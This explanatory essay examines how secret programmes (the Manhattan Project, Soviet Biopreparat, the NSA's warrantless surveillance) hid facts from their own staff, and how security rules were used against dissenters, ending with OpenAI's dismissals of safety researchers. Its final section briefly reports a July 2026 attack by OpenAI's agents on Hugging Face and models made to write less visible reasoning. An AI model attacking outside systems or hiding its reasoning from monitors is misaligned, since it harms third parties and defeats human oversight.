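Organised dissent came from Chicago, where a committee led by James Franck wrote a report on the political consequences of the bomb. Franck, Donald Hughes, James Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, Joyce Stearns and Szilard signed it on 11 June 1945. They predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust in the United States and set off an arms race. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other countries first, in a desert or on a barren island.

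The Franck Report describes its signatories as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" and gives this as their reason for speaking up on a political matter, since almost nobody else could.

Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see Stimson. Compton left it with one of Stimson's aides, along with a letter objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. It's unclear whether Stimson read the report. On 16 June a panel of four scientists (Compton, Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Enrico Fermi) advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

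Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman. Fifty-nine people signed an early version, dated 3 July, and 70, including Szilard, signed a milder one dated 17 July. Nearly all worked at the Chicago laboratory, and they included biologists and well-known physicists such as Eugene Wigner. Of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and Nickson signed. The petitioners asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved.

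The petition went up the chain of command from Szilard to Compton on 19 July, to Nichols on the 24th and to Groves the next day. Groves, who had put Szilard under surveillance, kept it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman was still abroad after a conference in Germany, and there's no sign that he saw it before the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

The petitioners' request to the president went through Groves, who was far from neutral because he was carrying out the plan they wanted reconsidered. In the foreword to his memoir, partly reprinted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025), he wrote that he was responsible for the success of the bomb's use against Japan, including the choice of target cities. The public learned about the argument much later. In 1963, the newspaper article *Secret Revealed After 18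 Years* presented the dispute between Szilard and Groves as news from long-secret files.

### Was knowledge enough?

Workers had to know about the bomb to object to its use, but knowing did not always lead to dissent. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos knew the project's purpose, and only Rotblat is known to have left because of it.

Timing explains part of the difference between Los Alamos and Chicago. The Chicago laboratory had done most of its wartime work by 1945, so its scientists had time to think about what would follow. Those at Los Alamos were working as hard as they could until they tested the first bomb on 16 July, and Szilard's final petition is dated 17 July.

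They also had less chance to sign. Szilard sent his petition to Teller at Los Alamos and asked him to circulate it. Teller declined after consulting Oppenheimer, who disapproved of scientists using their position to make political statements. The lack of signatures from Los Alamos is therefore weak evidence of how many people there would have signed. Scientists there had discussed the bomb's effect on civilisation earlier that year, at a meeting organised by the physicist Robert Wilson. Oppenheimer came and argued for finishing the work, and the scientists carried on.

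Even in Chicago, scientists disagreed. When the laboratory polled 150 of them on 12 July, 15% wanted to leave the bomb's use to the military, and 46% preferred a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Another 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and 13% opposed any military use in that war. The most popular option was ambiguous, because "military demonstration" could describe an attack on a city.

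Compartmentalization also left the people who understood the bomb unable to judge the military argument for using it. The objectors knew what the bomb could do, but they lacked facts they needed to make their case, including what American codebreakers had learned about Japan's willingness to surrender and how the generals planned to invade. Oppenheimer later said that the four scientists on the government's panel "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan".

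Nobody knows how many workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford would have protested if they had known what their work was for. Probably few would have, since a Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% of Americans approved of the bombings. But even 1% of the workforce would have been more than a thousand people.

### The limits of the comparison

Groves had powers that no company has. Counterintelligence officers could get suspected spies drafted into the Army and posted where they would learn nothing useful. The government asked every editor and broadcaster in the country not to mention atomic energy. Staff accepted censorship and travel restrictions partly because the country was at war. Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor at Hanford, said in a 1986 interview that living there was "almost like being in prison". Oppenheimer could let scientists talk openly within Los Alamos because they were isolated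 from the outside, but a company can't isolate staff who go home every evening.

The project also had a single owner, the American state, and no commercial competitor could offer its engineers a higher salary for the same work. Most of the spies volunteered out of political conviction, not for money. An AI company has more reason to worry that staff will leave and take its secrets to a rival. But its employees can find similar work elsewhere, so they may lose less by resigning in protest than a scientist would have in 1945.

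In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein complained that almost every week someone called for a new one, whether for cancer or solar power. He was criticizing the project's reputation as a general example of applied science, but its secrecy is just as hard to reproduce elsewhere.

The dissenters in Chicago and at Los Alamos did not witness a broken promise either, because the government had made no public promise about the bomb that a worker could have seen it break. Franck and Szilard objected to a decision that their superiors had the authority to make. To do so, they needed to know only that the bomb existed and roughly what it would do. An employee checking whether an organisation has kept a specific promise usually needs more detailed facts, the kind that Groves's rule hid even from many people who knew about the bomb.

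## Have secret programmes hidden violations from their own staff?

Soviet and American officials have both used compartments that kept staff from seeing that their work was illegal or legally doubtful. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned them. The United States intercepted communications without the court orders that a 1978 law seemed to require. Both programmes were subject to published rules, unlike the Manhattan Project, which had made no public promise about the bomb. Staff who knew enough could have checked their work against those rules.

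### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. When it signed, the Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

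Biopreparat was the civilian arm of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas reconstructed its history in *The Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), largely from interviews with people who had worked there. They found that Biopreparat managed a top-secret project, code-named Ferment, that used genetic engineering to make strains of disease that had never existed in nature. A review of their book in Strategic Studies Quarterly puts the programme's workforce at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. That figure covers the whole Soviet effort over 65 years, including other ministries and agencies, so Biopreparat itself was smaller.

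Officials explained Biopreparat's work in three different ways, depending on how close the listener was to the weapons. They told outsiders that it did civilian biotechnology. This was easy to believe because the government had ordered ministries in 1974 to apply biotechnology to medicine, farming and industry.

Another explanation was defence against germ attacks. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes offensive and defensive research side by side, often in the same institutes. The defensive research produced real vaccines, including one against anthrax that the health ministry licensed for people in 1953. A scientist who grew anthrax could therefore honestly believe it was for a vaccine.

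The KGB, the Soviet security service, told people who knew they were making weapons that the Americans were making them too. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been obliged to attend briefings where it made this claim. The claim was false, since President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Some of the scientists found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that a KGB officer told him about the treaty when he joined. The officer said the Americans had also signed it and were lying, and Alibek believed him.

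The KGB didn't always hide the violation from its staff. Alibek knew about the treaty and about his own work, which is enough to make him a witness, but he thought his country was responding to a violation by the United States. He couldn't get the reliable information about the United States that he would have needed to find out otherwise.

Some Soviet leaders may have believed the same story. American intelligence had spread false reports of a continuing US programme, which appear to have led the Soviets to produce more anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, toured former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. The minister complained that the visit had been superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have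 seen evidence that the Americans had stopped, but may not have passed it on.

| Group | What they could know | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Staff without clearance | Biopreparat did civilian biotechnology. | That some of its laboratories worked on weapons. |
| Scientists in secret laboratories | Their own weapons research, and the KGB's account of American work. | Any way to check that account. |
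| Biopreparat's managers | More of the research, and whatever military colleagues let slip. | Who had made the main decisions, and how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. |
| A few senior officers and party leaders | The decisions and the plans. | In some cases, perhaps, the truth about the United States. |

Zilinskas writes that the Soviet biological programme was more secret than the nuclear one because only the biological work was about to become illegal. Access required an "F clearance", which very few officials held in the early years. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners and weapons analysts about military strategy. The interviews fill two volumes, neither of which contains the word "biological".

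### What the defectors could prove

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He could describe his own institute's work in detail, but much of what he knew about the rest of the programme was second-hand. For example, he told his debriefers that the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had started the programme's expansion by writing a memorandum to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum, but friends at the Academy of Sciences had told him what it said.

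Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with the Soviet government, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. David Kelly, a British member of the team, later wrote that their hosts kept them out of some laboratories and argued over access to a chamber for testing explosive sprays. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. The technicians probably saw only a small part of the programme and may not have known that the smallpox work was sensitive, but they revealed a fact their superiors wanted to hide.

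Alibek could say far more than Pasechnik, because his job covered all of Biopreparat. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation to the United States, saw abandoned weapons buildings and concluded that the KGB had misled him. He moved to America the following year. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* reports that Western experts generally consider him reliable on what he knew firsthand.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas's research broadly supports that judgement. Their interviews support Alibek's account of the KGB briefings. But they also found that nobody at Biopreparat, including managers, had the clearance to learn about top-level decisions or war plans, so what Alibek wrote about how the Soviet Union would have used its weapons was at best informed hearsay.

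Alibek's story about the Battle of Stalingrad is weaker still. He suspected that in 1942 the Red Army had infected German troops there with tularemia, a disease caught from animals. He relied partly on an old officer who told him that scientists in Kirov had developed the weapon in 1941. According to Zilinskas, the army's germ-warfare institute moved to Kirov only during the battle, which began in August 1942. He also says the Soviets concentrated on defence against natural disease during the war.

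This check has limits, because Leitenberg and Zilinskas also relied on interviews and on weapons scientists' memoirs. The Soviet documents on the offensive programme remain classified. The strongest confirmation came in 1992, when Russian president Boris Yeltsin said publicly that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have gone back to calling the programme defensive, and in 2016 the military institutes were still closed to outsiders.

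### The President's Surveillance Program

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain calls and emails entering or leaving the United States without a court order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required one from a special court. The NSA also gathered phone and internet records in bulk. Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days.

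The programme's legality is still disputed. Brenner (2021), who became the NSA's inspector general six months after it began, believes it violated the act on its face. The White House argued that Congress could not limit the president's wartime powers in this way. Two federal judges later ruled against the government, but appeals courts overturned both rulings on grounds other than the programme's legality.

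Congress ordered the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of five agencies to investigate. They interviewed about 200 people and published the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Several central figures refused to be interviewed or did not reply, including John Ashcroft, the attorney general, and David Addington, the vice president's lawyer. The White House's account therefore comes mainly from Alberto Gonzales, who was Bush's chief lawyer at the time.

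| When | Who got access |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | Ashcroft, on the day he approved the programme; John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer; four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees |
| January 2002 | Royce Lamberth, chief judge of the surveillance court |
| August 2002 | Joel Brenner, the NSA's inspector general |
| 2003 | Patrick Philbin, who took over from Yoo; later Jack Goldsmith, the new head of Yoo's office |
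| Early 2004 | James Comey, the deputy attorney general |
| Mid-2004 | The first Justice Department lawyers responsible for terrorism prosecutions |
| Never | Jay Bybee, Yoo's supervisor |

According to a leaked draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), 3,033 people had clearance for the programme at some point before January 2007, including 1,936 at the NSA and 64 at the Justice Department. By June 2002 more than 500 people had it. But until May 2003 only three people at the Justice Department, outside the FBI, had clearance: Ashcroft, Yoo and James Baker, who dealt with the surveillance court.

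Baker had to discover the programme for himself. According to Noble (2015), in *Classified Report Reveals How a Government Lawyer Discovered a Secret NSA Surveillance*, he noticed "strange, unattributed" language in an ordinary application for a surveillance warrant and looked for its source. The chief judge eventually learned of the programme too. Baker was able to discover it because information from the secret compartment had got into his routine paperwork, which he knew well enough to notice something odd.

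Even with clearance, most of the NSA's operational staff could not read the president's authorisation, which the director, Michael Hayden, kept in a safe. They included the manager who approved which people's calls and emails to intercept. The agency's lawyers answered questions as they came up. An internal investigation found that this arrangement was a primary cause of two early violations of the authorisation. In March 2003, on the inspector general's advice, Hayden began sending three managers letters that explained what the authorisation allowed.

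CIA analysts knew even less about the programme. About every 45 days they wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, at first without knowing what it was for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph recommending that the president renew the surveillance. A White House official had originally given him that paragraph. An analyst could have checked every word of her assessment without learning that it helped to justify a secret programme.

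Brenner took office in April 2002 and got access to the programme in August, ten months after the surveillance had begun. Hayden needed the White House's permission to admit him. The NSA's draft suggests that Bush wanted to wait until the agency had a permanent inspector general instead of an acting one, but emptywheel's *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports* points out that this can't explain the four months after Brenner took office. One lesson Brenner draws in *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco* is that nobody can oversee a programme without fully understanding its terms.

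### One lawyer's opinion

Yoo worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the rest of the government what the law allows. Its lawyers normally review one another's opinions rigorously before issuing them. Yoo was the only one of them with access to the surveillance programme, so none of his colleagues could check his opinion on it. He finished the opinion on 2 November 2001, four weeks after Ashcroft approved the programme. Bybee, his supervisor, learned years later from the press that Yoo had worked on the programme.

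The opinion had serious gaps. Yoo argued that Congress had not clearly meant the 1978 act to restrict the president on national security. He did not mention that the act allows surveillance without a warrant for the first 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. He also left out *Youngstown*, the leading Supreme Court case on the president's powers when Congress has legislated. He described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so parts of the programme had no legal opinion behind them.

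Others in the government were reassured by approvals that rested on this work. Hayden took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the programme was lawful. He told his staff that the NSA's general counsel had also found it legal, but the agency's lawyers never wrote down their reasoning. The NSA told telephone companies that the attorney general agreed the programme was lawful. When one company asked for a written opinion in 2003, Ashcroft sent a letter saying that the NSA's request was lawful and directing the company to comply. He later wrote that he had misunderstood some of the activities he was approving.

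Much as with Larch's untested checkpoint, each person had a genuine document from someone else and a reason to trust it, but here someone had chosen to keep the reviewers out. Ashcroft complained to the White House that it was "inconvenient" not to have his deputy or chief of staff admitted to the programme, and the White House approved neither. The Justice Department's inspector general couldn't establish how hard Ashcroft had pressed.

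Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House chose Philbin to replace him on the programme. Philbin read the opinions and found their reasoning flawed. Addington had resisted telling either Goldsmith or Comey about the programme, but Philbin persuaded him to admit Goldsmith to it, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA*. From August 2003 Philbin, and later Goldsmith, took their doubts to Ashcroft. They advised him to keep approving the programme while they looked for a better legal argument. They found one in the resolution authorising military force that Congress had passed after the attacks, but it covered only part of what the NSA was doing.

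### The confrontation of March 2004

Comey agreed with Goldsmith and Philbin once he had access to the programme, and Ashcroft agreed on 4 March 2004. That evening Ashcroft went into hospital with acute pancreatitis, and Comey took over as acting attorney general. The authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. On 6 March Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House that some of the activities had to stop.

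Dick Cheney, the vice president, warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives, but Comey still refused to approve the renewal. On 10 March the White House briefed eight congressional leaders without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales recalled that the leaders agreed the programme should go on, but three of them later disputed this.

That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, Bush's chief of staff, took the authorisation to Ashcroft in intensive care. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. According to Comey, Ashcroft set out his legal objections, then pointed to Comey and said that he was the attorney general now. Gonzales and Card left after about five minutes.

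Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales's approval in place of the Justice Department's. Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted resignation letters. On 12 March Bush spoke to Comey and Mueller separately. Comey thought from Bush's reaction that nobody had fully told him about the department's concerns, although Justice Department officials had been raising them with Bush's staff for weeks.

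On 17 March Bush decided to drop the activities that the lawyers could not support. The inspectors general did not say publicly what these were, but the NSA's draft shows that he ended the bulk collection of internet records that month. Most of the programme continued. In May, Goldsmith and Philbin completed a new 108-page opinion covering everything the NSA was still doing.

### Why the White House restricted access

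Gonzales said the president himself decided to keep the programme a "close hold". There was a strong case for keeping it secret from the public, because suspects who learned what the NSA could intercept might have stopped using those channels. The NSA also thought the ordinary court process was too slow, since data took four to six weeks to arrive after a request, and at least a day even in an emergency. The agency's inspector general found anecdotal evidence that officials had dropped the idea of asking Congress to change the law because a public debate would expose their methods.

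These reasons don't explain why the head of the Office of Legal Counsel had to be kept out while hundreds of people were let in. The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer, and concluded that the restrictions undermined the department's ability to do its job.

The restrictions on access also made the surveillance less useful. CIA officials complained that access went to too many senior managers and too few of the people who would have used the information. Noble reports that only 1.2% of the programme's tips between 2001 and 2004 contributed significantly to terrorism cases. Hayden still considered the programme a success and believed that it would almost certainly have located two of the September 11 hijackers.

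### How the two programmes came to light

| | Biopreparat | President's Surveillance Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who came closest to the full picture | A few senior officers and party leaders | A few White House officials and the NSA's director |
| What most staff lacked | Reliable information about the United States | The president's authorisation and the legal opinions |
| First effective challenge from inside | None known | August 2003, after 22 months |
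| How outsiders found out | A defector, 14 years after the convention took effect | Officials talked to The New York Times, which published after four years |
| Official admission | 1992, after 17 years | December 2005, within days |

The American programme met resistance sooner mainly because the government replaced officials whose job was to ask whether it was legal. The newcomers had not written the earlier opinions, so they could find fault with them without criticising their own work. But this depended on luck, because if Yoo had stayed until 2005, Philbin might never have read his opinions. The challengers' rank also mattered. The White House worried when the head of the FBI threatened to resign, and it probably would have worried less if an NSA analyst had done so.

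Like Baker, Thomas Tamm started with only a partial view. He was a Justice Department lawyer with no access to the programme, but he noticed that certain warrant applications went only to the chief judge. A colleague told him that whatever lay behind them was probably illegal. He said in 2008 that he had telephoned The New York Times, which spoke to about a dozen officials in all and held the story for around a year at the White House's request before publishing it.

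The Soviet programme had also shown outward signs. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Local doctors saw the patients but had no access to the plant, and no one from inside the programme reached the West until ten years later.

### The programmes nobody has exposed

These delays can't be used to estimate how long a hidden violation usually lasts. Suppose governments had run ten such programmes, and three had come to light after two, four and 14 years. Their average delay would be just under seven years, but the other seven programmes would still be secret, some perhaps for decades. Hagen's objection to Grimes's leak rates also applies here.

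The two cases also cannot show how often secret programmes break rules, because those that obey the law rarely attract investigators. Both cases are unusually well documented. Congress forced the inspectors general to find out who had known what, and the Soviet Union's collapse freed many of its scientists to talk. A programme that ended quietly under a government that survived might leave no account.

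Even these two programmes remain partly hidden. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, tried to end the biological programme, but the United States and Britain never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas. The public learned only from the 2013 leak of the NSA's draft that Bush had stopped the bulk collection of internet records in 2004.

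## Can security rules be turned against staff who dissent?

Managers can use a security rule to punish a dissenter, because people who handle secrets break such rules fairly often. When an employee who has criticised management is fired after breaking one, outsiders usually can't tell whether the violation was the reason or an excuse. The American government has faced such disputes since the Manhattan Project. Since 2024 OpenAI has dismissed five researchers who had worked on AI safety, each for allegedly leaking or mishandling information.

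### How a rule becomes a pretext

An evaluator at Larch thinks the pathogen tests for Juniper, an unreleased model, are too easy, and her manager disagrees. She isn't a biologist, so she wants to ask one at a university. To get a useful answer, she has to describe the tests and roughly how the model did on them. Larch forbids staff to discuss an unreleased model with anyone outside that model's compartment. She leaves out Juniper's name and exact scores when she consults the biologist, but she has probably still broken the rule.

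A colleague who was happy with the tests would have had no reason to contact the biologist. So this rule will catch dissenters more often than other staff even if Larch enforces it impartially.

Larch writes its rules broadly because it can't predict which detail a rival could use. A ban on sharing "non-public information about models" covers both a training method worth millions and the news that a release has slipped by a week. If each of Larch's 2,000 staff breaks the ban once a month, there are 24,000 violations a year. The security team might have time to pursue only 50 of them, so someone has to choose which ones.

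The evidence is usually secret too. Larch can't publish the evaluator's message without revealing the information it wanted to protect, and she can't publish it in her own defence without breaking the rule again. Larch may also not want to tell her how it found the message.

Larch then announces that it dismissed someone for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. An honest company would say this, but so would a company that wanted to get rid of a critic, so the announcement is almost no evidence either way. The evaluator's denial isn't much better evidence. Both sides may be partly right, if she did break the rule but a less troublesome employee would have received only a warning.

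### Szilard

Leo Szilard, who later organised the petition against bombing Japan, annoyed Leslie Groves by complaining about how the Manhattan Project was run. On 28 October 1942, about five weeks after taking charge of the project, Groves drafted a letter for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, to send to the attorney general. In it he called the Hungarian-born Szilard an enemy alien and proposed interning him for the rest of the war. Stimson refused to send it.

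Groves had agents follow Szilard instead. They noted that he often bought food in delicatessens and was absent-minded. In June 1943 Groves conceded that the surveillance had found nothing useful but ordered it to continue, reasoning that one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information.

General Leslie Groves was right that a spy needs little contact, since Klaus Fuchs gave away the bomb's design in a handful of meetings with a courier. But that reasoning meant Szilard could never clear himself, however long agents watched him and found nothing. Fuchs, who gave his superiors no trouble, attracted little suspicion.

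On 4 July 1945, the day after the date on the first version of the petition, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him when they met in 1943. Groves was looking for a past security violation by someone who was then organising a protest. He had already distrusted Szilard for nearly three years, so the timing doesn't prove that the protest prompted the letter. The government never charged Szilard with a violation.

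### Oppenheimer

J. Robert Oppenheimer had a more serious lapse on his record. In early 1943 a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told him about a man who could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part, but he waited months to report the approach to security officers and then gave them a false story. Groves knew of this by the end of the year and kept him in charge of Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army, reviewed his file in 1947 and cleared him again.

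In October 1949 a committee of scientists that Oppenheimer chaired advised the Atomic Energy Commission against rushing to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead anyway. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had run Oak Ridge during the war, brought the charges. Nearly all of them concerned Communist associations and the Chevalier affair, but the last concerned Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

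A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer could use classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not cleared to read. The FBI also listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and told Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, what it learned. The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets, yet it voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, a day before the clearance would have expired. The commission's majority said it had relied on defects in his character and on his associations, not on his views about the bomb.

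The officials who cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1947 had known most of the facts later used to revoke his clearance. The rules had changed in the meantime, although his defenders concluded that only his opinions had. In April 1953, President Eisenhower ordered agencies to employ people only where this was clearly consistent with national security. A strict official could have reached the same decision about someone who had never expressed an opinion on the hydrogen bomb.

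In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision to revoke his clearance because the commission had run a flawed process that broke its own regulations. She did not reconsider whether he should have kept his clearance. Even with the FBI's files open, it was easier to show that the hearing was unfair than to determine what a fair one would have decided.

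### Egan and PPD-19

Thomas Egan's case made it much harder for dissenters to challenge the loss of a security clearance, though he was not a dissenter himself. The Navy hired him in 1981 as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. It later refused him a clearance because of criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, and dismissed him because the job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears complaints from federal employees.

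In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying an employee a security clearance. The board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures. The justices reasoned that a clearance decision predicts how someone will behave, and that outsiders lack the expertise to judge that prediction. They left Congress free to allow more review.

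Lower courts then applied *Egan* to people who said the stated reason was a cover for discrimination or reprisal. Judges can't test such a claim without deciding whether the security concern was genuine, which *Egan* largely bars them from doing. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington made a narrow exception that lets an employee sue if a colleague acting from bias or in reprisal knowingly gave security staff false information.

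In October 2012, President Obama signed PPD-19, a directive that forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in reprisal for a lawful report of wrongdoing. An employee who thinks this has happened can go to the agency's inspector general, and then ask for a review by three inspectors general from outside the agency. They can only recommend a remedy, because the head of the agency makes the final decision. Congress wrote similar protection into law in 2014.

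The evidence on how well this works is thin and mostly discouraging. In 2018 The Daily Beast described an unpublished review of 190 complaints of reprisal at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had upheld one of them, after 742 days. Not all the complaints were about clearances, and nobody knows how many of the other 189 were justified. But if only one in ten of the 190 was, the agencies failed to uphold 18 of the 19 justified complaints.

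Outside reviewers have occasionally reached a different conclusion. In 2016, a panel of outside inspectors general found that George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, had retaliated against an employee, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The Pentagon's inspector general had earlier rejected the complaint. NSA staff were supposed to report wrongdoing to Ellard's office.

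### Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 after an internal investigation into leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which drew on a report by the technology news site The Information, said it was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was on a team looking for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people.

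The memo on Chinese infiltration that Aschenbrenner shared with directors in 2023 was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", NDTV reported. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him he would have received only a warning if not for this memo, according to *openai 8 the right to warn*. The main official reason for his dismissal was a different document, which he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He says it was a harmless brainstorming document that he sent to three people, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

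An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with much of what he had since said about its security.

Both sides agree that he sent a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who sent the same document and had never written the memo. If his account of the conversation is accurate, OpenAI would not have, but he is the only public source for that conversation. He criticized OpenAI for protecting its secrets too loosely, so one might have expected a manager who wanted stricter security to welcome the criticism.

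The silence of other departing staff is weak evidence that they accepted the official reasons for their exits. Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that news broke in May 2024 that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad secrecy and non-disparagement agreements or lose company shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms.

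### The leak inquiry of 2026

At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing from the reasoning it writes before it answers. Jasmine Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use. She had also signed a public call to slow AI development.

In the summer of 2026, researchers at several labs were discussing models that would write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such models. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel with two dozen colleagues. By August, he and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a director and a senior executive. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and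 that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt through METR's inquiry into the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had named Korbak to the team working with METR, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, Korbak argued that METR was not getting enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to make sure that outsiders could not see OpenAI's intellectual property.

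On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused. Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating a leak.

The rest of the story comes mainly from a Wall Street Journal account that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the three had set those messages to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the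 same day and fired them. The Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October.

Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email, which had nothing to do with Signal. She had permission to access it to help with recruiting. She says she asked OpenAI to remove the access nearly a year earlier, but the IT staff failed to do so, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove the access and didn't share the contents with anyone. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

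### The two accounts

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI first said three people, whom it did not name, had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company added that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company cited a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

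The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without examples, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He thinks the three were fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Greenblatt also denies being the source of any leak.

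On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They argue that they had no motive to leak, because the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They say they followed the rules in force at the time, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face inquiry during the inquiry itself. They also mention rumours inside the company that they had shared a board-level memo, an accusation they say nobody ever put to them.

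The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to stop making its models harder to monitor. It also asks for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader told staff that OpenAI strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who criticised the dismissals, pointed out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it.

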